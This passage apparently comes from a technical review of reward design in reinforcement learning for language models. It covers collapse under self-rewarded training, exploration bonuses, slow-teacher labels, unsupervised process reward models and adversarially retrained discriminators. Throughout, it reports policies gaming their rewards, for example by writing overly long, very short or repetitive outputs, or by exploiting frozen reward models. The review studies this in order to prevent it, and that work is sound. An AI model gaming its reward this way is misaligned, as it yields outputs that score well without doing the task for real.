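He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how the majority grows. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If each round of training found the best policy for the current labels, starting from the current model, the new probability would be

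$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 44% rises to 68%, 85% and 94% over three rounds. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but by less. He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

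This proof depends heavily on the assumption that the majority never changes, which is realistic once one answer is far ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. In runs of 300 steps, none of 1,792 decided questions later changed its leading answer.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for low entropy. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer.

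Taking more samples does not help when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the case of two possible answers, where the model's most frequent answer is wrong whenever a single sample is right less than half the time. With 33 samples, the majority vote is correct about 88% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 12% of the time if each has a 40% chance. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the errors are scattered.

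### Why many questions end with the same answer

The single-question theory does not explain why different questions should end with the same answer. Collapse depends on the size of the training set, which is an important clue. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

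Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that all the questions share. Suppose there are $N$ questions with two possible answers, + and −. On question $i$, the model gives + the probability $p_i=1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, and its preference $z_i$ has two parts:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to question $i$ alone, while $v$ shifts every question towards the same answer, as a general liking for the number 1 would. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared part. With three samples per question, majority-vote training pushes a preference by an average of

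$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which always favours the answer that is already ahead. With learning rate $\eta$, the questions then move according to

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term makes each question more certain of its own answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows because each question comes up less often. The second term does not shrink, because every question trains $v$.

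If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on $v$ cancel. Suppose sampling noise then shifts all of them slightly towards +. While $p$ is between 21% and 79%, $F$ gets stronger as the model becomes more certain of its answer, so the questions leaning towards + push harder, those leaning towards − push less, and the shift grows. Outside that range, $F$ weakens as certainty increases, and the shift dies away.

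The outcome depends on whether the questions become certain of their own answers before the shared shift overwhelms them. More questions slow the first process and give the second more time. Collapse begins at about

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

questions, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial noise, $a$ is the initial strength of the preferences and $F^\star$ is the largest value of $F$. More confident models have a higher threshold, which fits the success of training on DAPO's easiest third.

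In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 questions. Its closeness to the 512 in He and colleagues' experiment means little, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model. Better evidence comes from a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built a version whose preference exactly reverses when the two halves of the input are swapped, so no parameter can push every input towards the same answer. This version never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias back, and with a strong enough bias almost every run collapsed.

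The theory was less accurate at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions from the untrained network's parameters were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, and they usually underestimated the risk of collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

To encourage variety across questions, Ding added a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch. Since majority voting already lowers the entropy of the answers to each question, the two together resemble a reward for mutual information between question and answer. The bonus stopped the Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave both answers about equally often, depending on some pattern in the digits unrelated to their sums.

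Training on a small set of problems keeps the model from giving the same answer to every question, even if the labels are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers used as labels was correct, yet accuracy on two competition tests had risen. They attribute the gain to the model becoming more certain on other problems, where its preferred answer was right. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

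Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Measuring the time to collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study terms in the training objective that keep a model's answers spread out, which they call exploration. In their model of a single question, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable when exploration is weak, and only spread-out policies are stable when it is strong. At intermediate strengths, both kinds can be stable, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

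When the reward is the probability that another sample agrees and exploration pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ answers equal probability, the boundaries are $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. Above the upper boundary, the model avoids collapse but ends up guessing at random.

A bonus for rare answers is less drastic. In a group of $G$ samples, each sample receives an extra reward of $-c\log(N_a/G)$, where $N_a$ is the number of samples with the same answer. Near collapse, a typical group that still provides a training signal has $G-1$ samples of the leading answer and one of another. The leading answer earns 1 plus a tiny bonus, and the other answer earns only the bonus $c\log G$. The difference is

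$$c\log G-\left[1-c\log\frac{G-1}{G}\right]=c\log(G-1)-1$$

The rare answer therefore gains probability only if $c>1/\log(G-1)$, which is 0.369 for $G=16$.

This threshold applies if the bonus is part of the reward before GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. In the group above, with 16 samples, that spread is 0.24, so the division turns the majority answer's advantage of 1 into about 4.1. A bonus added after the division does not grow with it and has to be larger. A model whose answers are still varied needs less than one that has nearly collapsed:

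| Samples per question | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| After the division, varied answers | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| After the division, near collapse | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

Hwang and Hwang tested these thresholds on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 multiple-choice questions with one of ten letters. Every run collapsed with a bonus at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. In the collapsed runs, the model settled on the same letter for most of the questions. A theory that treats each question separately does not predict this, but the shared parameters Ding describes would explain it.

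In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to 128 mathematics problems, with 8 samples per problem. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the initial leading answer was wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the initially undecided problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to 2% or less, while adding it after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

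The next table gives accuracy for the bonus before the division. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is. For the last column, a separate reward model chose the best of 32 solutions.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
| Majority vote | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

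The bonus kept more correct answers available but eliminated nearly all of the improvement in single answers. The untrained model was better than either trained one for a user who has a good way to choose among samples.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the right answer 30%. To overtake the wrong answer, the right answer would first have to become equally likely. But the majority reward and the rare-answer bonus apply to all answers in the same way, so the probabilities of two equally likely answers change by the same amount on average and stay equal. Hwang and Hwang prove that the order of the probabilities therefore never changes. Exploration can keep the right answer at 30% instead of letting its probability fall toward zero, but it cannot make the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

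The proof covers only the average update for one question. Sampling noise and shared parameters can change the order, and some collapsed questions did switch letters in the multiple-choice test. However, nothing makes such a switch favour the correct answer.

Correcting a wrong majority requires information that distinguishes a right answer from a popular one. *CoRE* (2026) looks for it in the solutions themselves, using the model's confidence and a graph of how the solutions relate to one another. A small group of confident, coherent solutions can then outweigh a larger group. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, *CoRE* improved accuracy by 21.7 points over the untrained model, compared with 20.4 for majority voting, so the extra information helped only a little.

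When checking an answer is easier than finding one, checking can provide more information. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The same model wrote solutions and then judged whether each was correct. Its judgements got worse around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. The method's success depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

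### Rewards for confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being certain of its own text. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each.

| Reward | What raises the score | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
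| Probability | High probability of the whole text | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen words | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three failures. The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words). If each has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model gets a higher reward by stopping early. The two entropy rewards take an average instead, which removes the advantage of short texts. But once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so each repetition improves the average.

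Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Tuning changed the timing of collapse but almost never prevented it. With the most stable settings, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

### Labels from a rephrased question or a slower model

In self-rewarded training, the model produces both the answers and the labels, so one change in its behaviour alters both. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them in two ways. Their first method has another language model rephrase each question. The majority answer to the original serves as the label for the rephrased version, and vice versa. An answer that depends on the wording of one version will often not match the label from the other.

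A constant answer still earns the full reward, since it is the majority answer to both versions. The method worked on MATH, a collection of 7,500 problems, but collapsed on 14,100 DAPO problems. Even on MATH, exchanging the labels added little, and most of the improvement came from the extra questions. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary majority voting scored 93.5% when trained on both versions and 89.8% when trained on the originals alone.

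The second method takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the current model's, starting at 1% and falling to 0.01%. If the current model suddenly answers "1" to everything, the teacher keeps giving its earlier answers, so the constant answer gets little reward.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO. MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024 are harder than GSM8K.

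| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 | 44.8 | 35.4 | 8.9 |
| Entropy | 76.6 | 82.8 | 43.4 | 12.8 |
| Labels from rephrased questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
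| Both methods | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |

The slow teacher beat every earlier method that didn't use true answers, and combining it with rephrased questions improved results slightly on three of the four tests. Much of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained model did far worse there than on the harder MATH500 problems. Training with true answers still worked clearly better on AIME 2024.

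The teacher also has to be updated during training. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, a setup similar to Shafayat and colleagues' fixed labels, its labels hardly became more accurate, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.4% on GSM8K instead of 94.0%. But an updated teacher gradually copies the current model, and if both gave the same answer to every question, that answer would again earn the full reward. Updating the teacher slowly makes this solution harder to reach but does not remove it from the objective.

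### One label for every solution

The same problem appears when a model learns to grade reasoning without labels. A process reward model judges the individual steps of a solution, and developers usually train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replaced those marks with a language model's own probabilities. To test whether the first error is at step $j$, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. The score is

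$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the language model gives to a plus and a minus after step $t$.

Language models judge more reliably when given several cases together, so Gadetsky and colleagues put a batch of marked solutions into one text and scored them jointly. But the joint score could become very high when every solution had the same label, such as an error at step 3, wherever the real errors were, because the earlier solutions act as examples and a language model readily continues a pattern. A process reward model trained on this score could therefore learn the degenerate strategy of giving every solution the same label.

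Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction for this effect. They also used an entropy bonus to stop the process reward model from becoming certain too early, and set the bonus's weight by watching for collapse during training. Like DiverseGRPO's bonus for varied images, this bonus would not by itself make the labels depend on the solutions.

The trained model did learn to find errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, its F1 score on competition-level problems from Omni-MATH was 39.8, compared with 26.6 for the same language model scoring each solution separately. It was also harder to exploit as a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed reinforcement learning with it without signs of reward hacking, but collapsed in fewer than 50 updates when the reward came from a process reward model trained on human step labels. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually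 exploited both rewards.

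## Does retraining the discriminator during reinforcement learning prevent these solutions?

If developers freeze the reward model during reinforcement learning, the policy can move towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where a high score may not indicate good behaviour. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs corrects such errors, and it has prevented the worst failures in several direct comparisons. However, the policy then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. The retrained model can also repeat errors that earlier retraining had corrected, or give all of the policy's outputs nearly the same score.

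### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. A person compared pairs of clips of an agent's play, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. Throughout training, the person kept comparing new clips of the agent's current play.

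In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips covered only part of what can happen in the game, so the predictor learned only part of the true reward. Human error cannot explain the failure, because a program chose the better clip using the game's real score.

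Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen rewards on nine games. For each game, they froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than agents trained jointly with their reward models, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their actual score collapsed. A reward model that worked for one agent may therefore fail for another, because the new agent may reach situations that the first never produced.

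Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen. With joint training, annotators could mark an exploit as bad soon after it became common, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the labels contained errors.

Because the reward changes during training, Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that tolerate such changes. On Atari, they also trained the predictor before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows an untrained predictor might learn to play badly and never recover.

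Developers of language models often retrain the reward model in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds, using a model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The reward models were much smaller. The gap between learned and true reward shrank over the rounds but did not disappear, with only small gains after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Even with a retrained reward model, policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early exploitation. Restarting from the original model was more robust.

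### Learning from a teacher's text

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. If the teacher is proprietary, developers may have only its text and not its word probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD, for this case. The student $G$ is the generator, and the discriminator $D$ receives the prompt $x$ together with a response:

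$$\max_G\min_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,G(x))\big)\big]$$

Here $y_T$ is the teacher's response. The discriminator minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher's response always labelled as better. The student uses GRPO to maximise its reward, which is the discriminator's score for the student's response. Both networks update at every step.

Ye and colleagues compared joint training with using a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses, trained a discriminator on the outputs of that fixed student, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the chat test set. Joint training showed no such failure over thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator's training data probably included few or no student responses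 of that length, so training did little to make it score them low. With joint training, such responses enter the discriminator's next batch as examples to score low.

Joint training did not entirely stop responses from growing longer. On the chat test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's average response grew from 322 to 439 tokens, which was a third longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues reported only checkpoints with an acceptable response length, so the published averages may understate the growth.

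GAD starts with a warm-up, one pass through the data in which the student learns to copy the teacher's responses and the discriminator trains alongside it. The table shows the effect of removing either the student's or the discriminator's warm-up for a student with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each response with its own answer, and a score of 50 means it rated the two equally.

| Training | Chat test set | Other test sets |
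|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's responses only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training did no better than copying. Ye and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two networks that made the discriminator's feedback uninformative. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator could easily tell the two models apart at the start, which also weakened training. Increasing the discriminator's size from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's chat score from 48.9 to 47.8. *TAD* (2026), which applies adversarial distillation to robot control, omits the separate discriminator warm-up.

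A discriminator that receives the prompt may still ignore it. Like the pix2pix discriminator, it may distinguish the student's responses from the teacher's by style alone, at least until the student produces irrelevant responses in the teacher's style.

GAD helped much less with mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter student on competition problems. They compared it with a language-model judge that gives each answer one score, and with their own method, in which the teacher writes criteria for each problem and checks the student's answers against them.

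| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| Language-model judge | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| Teacher's criteria | 65.0% | 58.8% |

The judge, like the discriminator, reduces each answer to a single number, so this cannot explain GAD's small gain. The gain is more likely small because the discriminator can recognise the teacher's solutions without checking whether the mathematics is right.

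### Restoring variety to a chord accompaniment

A discriminator can also supplement another reward that the policy would otherwise exploit. The accompaniment model of Wu and colleagues chooses chords for a live melody, using only the earlier notes and chords at each sixteenth note. Its reward for a whole sequence is the equally weighted sum of a coherence reward, a set of rule-based penalties and an adversarial reward.

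The coherence reward comes from networks trained to distinguish real melody-chord pairs from mismatched ones. The rules penalise invalid output, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord more than four times in a row. Without the adversarial part, the policy still settled on a few simple chords that fitted the melody.

Wu and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with real ones. The adversarial reward is $-\log(1-D)$, as in GAIL, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a chord sequence is real. The policy receives this reward once per sequence, not at every step, so longer sequences do not automatically earn more.

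The discriminator receives only the chords, so it cannot detect whether they suit the melody. The coherence reward has to link the chords to the melody, just as the L1 loss linked the output to the input when pix2pix used an unconditional discriminator.

To keep the discriminator from improving too fast, GAPT limits its updates:

1. During the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updates once after every five.
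2. After that, it updates only when the average adversarial reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D\approx0.63$, so the second rule keeps the discriminator frozen until it classifies the policy's chords as more likely real than fake. The discriminator updated 67 times during 1,000 policy updates.

In the table, harmony is the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set of outputs. The last two columns are for a collection of songs that Wu and colleagues did not use to train the accompaniment model.

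| System | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GAPT, discriminator also receives melody | 0.467 | 23.5 | 0.443 | 10.1 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

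The gain in diversity is clear. Over three training runs on the first collection, GAPT averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5), compared with 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without the discriminator. The gain in harmony was 0.020, barely larger than GAPT's standard deviation of 0.017.

Giving the discriminator the melody made the results worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular melody-chord pairs from the training songs, which weakened its signal. A conditional discriminator was also less necessary here than in pix2pix, because the coherence reward already compared chords with melody.

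Neither the discriminator nor the coherence reward could replace the rule penalties. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards by producing sequences that broke the chord format. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1. Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony to 0.456 and did not raise diversity.

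Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymised systems: GAPT, the supervised model and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. They played a fixed melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. On average, they rated GAPT highest for how well the chords matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving them the same two chords.

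This study does not isolate the effect of the discriminator. The musicians did not try GAPT without its discriminator, and the ReaLchords version had trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections and lacked GAPT's bonus for varied output. The simulations provide better evidence because they compare GAPT with and without the discriminator.

### Forgetting earlier failures

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest responses can stop detecting mistakes the student made earlier. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student first invents facts and later starts refusing to answer. Once refusals replace the inventions, the discriminator receives few examples of invented facts and may stop penalising them, even though the student could return to producing them.

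They also derive what the discriminator learns. Let $\tau(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives response $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability of that response among the student examples used for training. The ideal score is

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. A response scores highly if the teacher gives it more often than the student does. The ideal score therefore changes whenever the student changes, even if the response itself does not.

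Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal scores of A and B then differ by $\log16\approx2.77$. If recent versions of the student gave A and B equally often, and half the discriminator's student examples come from those versions, the student examples are 35% A and 65% B. The difference falls to 2.01, so the reward reacts less strongly to the student's latest change.

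Ma and colleagues implemented this by storing 4,096 recent comparisons and drawing half of each discriminator batch from them. The student still trains only on its new responses. The table gives average scores over four test sets from three judge models, on the same scale as before.

| Judge | Qwen 7B, GAD | Qwen 7B, with stored comparisons | Llama 8B, GAD | Llama 8B, with stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
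| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains are modest, at 1.0 to 2.0 points, but every judge preferred the new method on every test set. The gains are also large relative to GAD's own improvement over simple copying of the teacher's responses, which was only 0.1 to 1.9 points with the Qwen student.

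The discriminator was also steadier with stored comparisons. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on new responses fell below chance six times with GAD and once with stored comparisons. Ma and colleagues note that each discriminator faced a different student, so these counts depend on both the student and the discriminator.

The evidence that the method prevents forgetting is indirect. The store covers only about 16 training steps, so a fault that disappears for longer than that drops out of the discriminator's data. Old examples can also bias the reward. If the student in the example above matched the teacher exactly, the ideal reward should be the same for A and B. But if half the examples still came from earlier students, A would score 0.77 higher, and training would push the student to produce A more often than the teacher's 80%. This bias fades as newer responses fill the store.

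### Scores that stop distinguishing responses

The discriminator's scores for the student's responses can also become too similar to guide training. GRPO compares the scores of the student's responses to the same prompt, while the discriminator trains to rank the teacher's response above all of them. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that these aims conflict, because for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's responses have the same score.

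For example, suppose one discriminator scores the teacher's response 2 and two student responses 0. Its average loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})\approx0.127$. If a second discriminator also scores the teacher's response 2 but scores the student responses −1 and 1, their average score is still 0, but the average loss rises to 0.181. The second discriminator would be more useful to the student if it gave the better response the higher score.

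Nearly equal scores also make training sensitive to noise, because GRPO divides by their spread. In a GAD run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of response groups had a spread below 0.15 times the overall spread of scores, and this share hardly changed during the run. With a smaller student, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

Cui and colleagues' method, GRGC, makes two changes. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. It sorts the $N$ scores for a prompt and compares them with evenly ranked points $q_j$ from a bell-shaped distribution, centred on the group's average $\mu_x$:

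$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\big(r_{(j)}-\mu_x-q_j\big)^2$$

The second change standardises the scores and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping their signs. This widens the gaps between responses that are far from the average.

The share of groups with little spread fell below 2%, and every remaining such group contained eight identical responses. The next table shows the chat scores Qwen2.5-72B gave a 3-billion-parameter student after one and two passes of adversarial training.

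| Version | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Spread penalty only | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| Power transformation only | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

After one pass, the judge preferred 25.1% of responses to the reference answer with GAD and 45.3% with both changes. Human raters showed the same trend.

The spread penalty controls the spacing of the scores but not their order. A discriminator could satisfy it by ranking responses according to an irrelevant detail. The penalty also forces the discriminator to spread out the scores of equally good responses. The higher judged quality suggests that the order was usually informative on chat prompts. On mathematics, where GAD's discriminator gave little useful guidance, wider gaps between the scores of wrongly ordered answers could do harm.

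### The cost of keeping a reward up to date

Updating a reward model requires labels that remain trustworthy as the policy changes. GAD takes these labels from stored teacher responses, and GAPT takes them from real songs. In self-rewarded training, the policy supplies the labels, and updating them allowed the collapse that fixed labels delayed or prevented. *Cooper* (2025) trains a policy together with a reward model that checks answers against a reference. It reports less reward hacking than with a static reward model, but its updates still depend on other language models.

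Retraining on known exploits may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Their method, Dynalize, uses a language model to look for exploits during training and write penalties for them, which a judge applies to every response. Dynalize still helped after they had retrained the reward model on the exploits it had found.

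The resources needed for retraining depend on where the labels come from. For Christiano and colleagues, 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. In Wolf and colleagues' best method, training the reward model takes more computation every round because the old comparisons stay in the data. Hong and colleagues' criteria require new calls to the teacher at every step, while GAD can reuse its stored responses.

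GAD needs more computation mainly because it trains a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer, so each step updates two models of equal size. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors, or about 480 processor-hours. The later improvements add little computation, since stored comparisons replace new ones in a batch of the same size and GRGC adds about 0.04 seconds to a 62-second step.

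Joint training also makes progress harder to measure. A frozen reward model applies the same standard throughout training, while a discriminator's standard changes as it trains against the current student. A falling reward can therefore mean either that the student has become worse or that the discriminator has improved. Developers need a separate evaluation to decide when to stop, and Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores.
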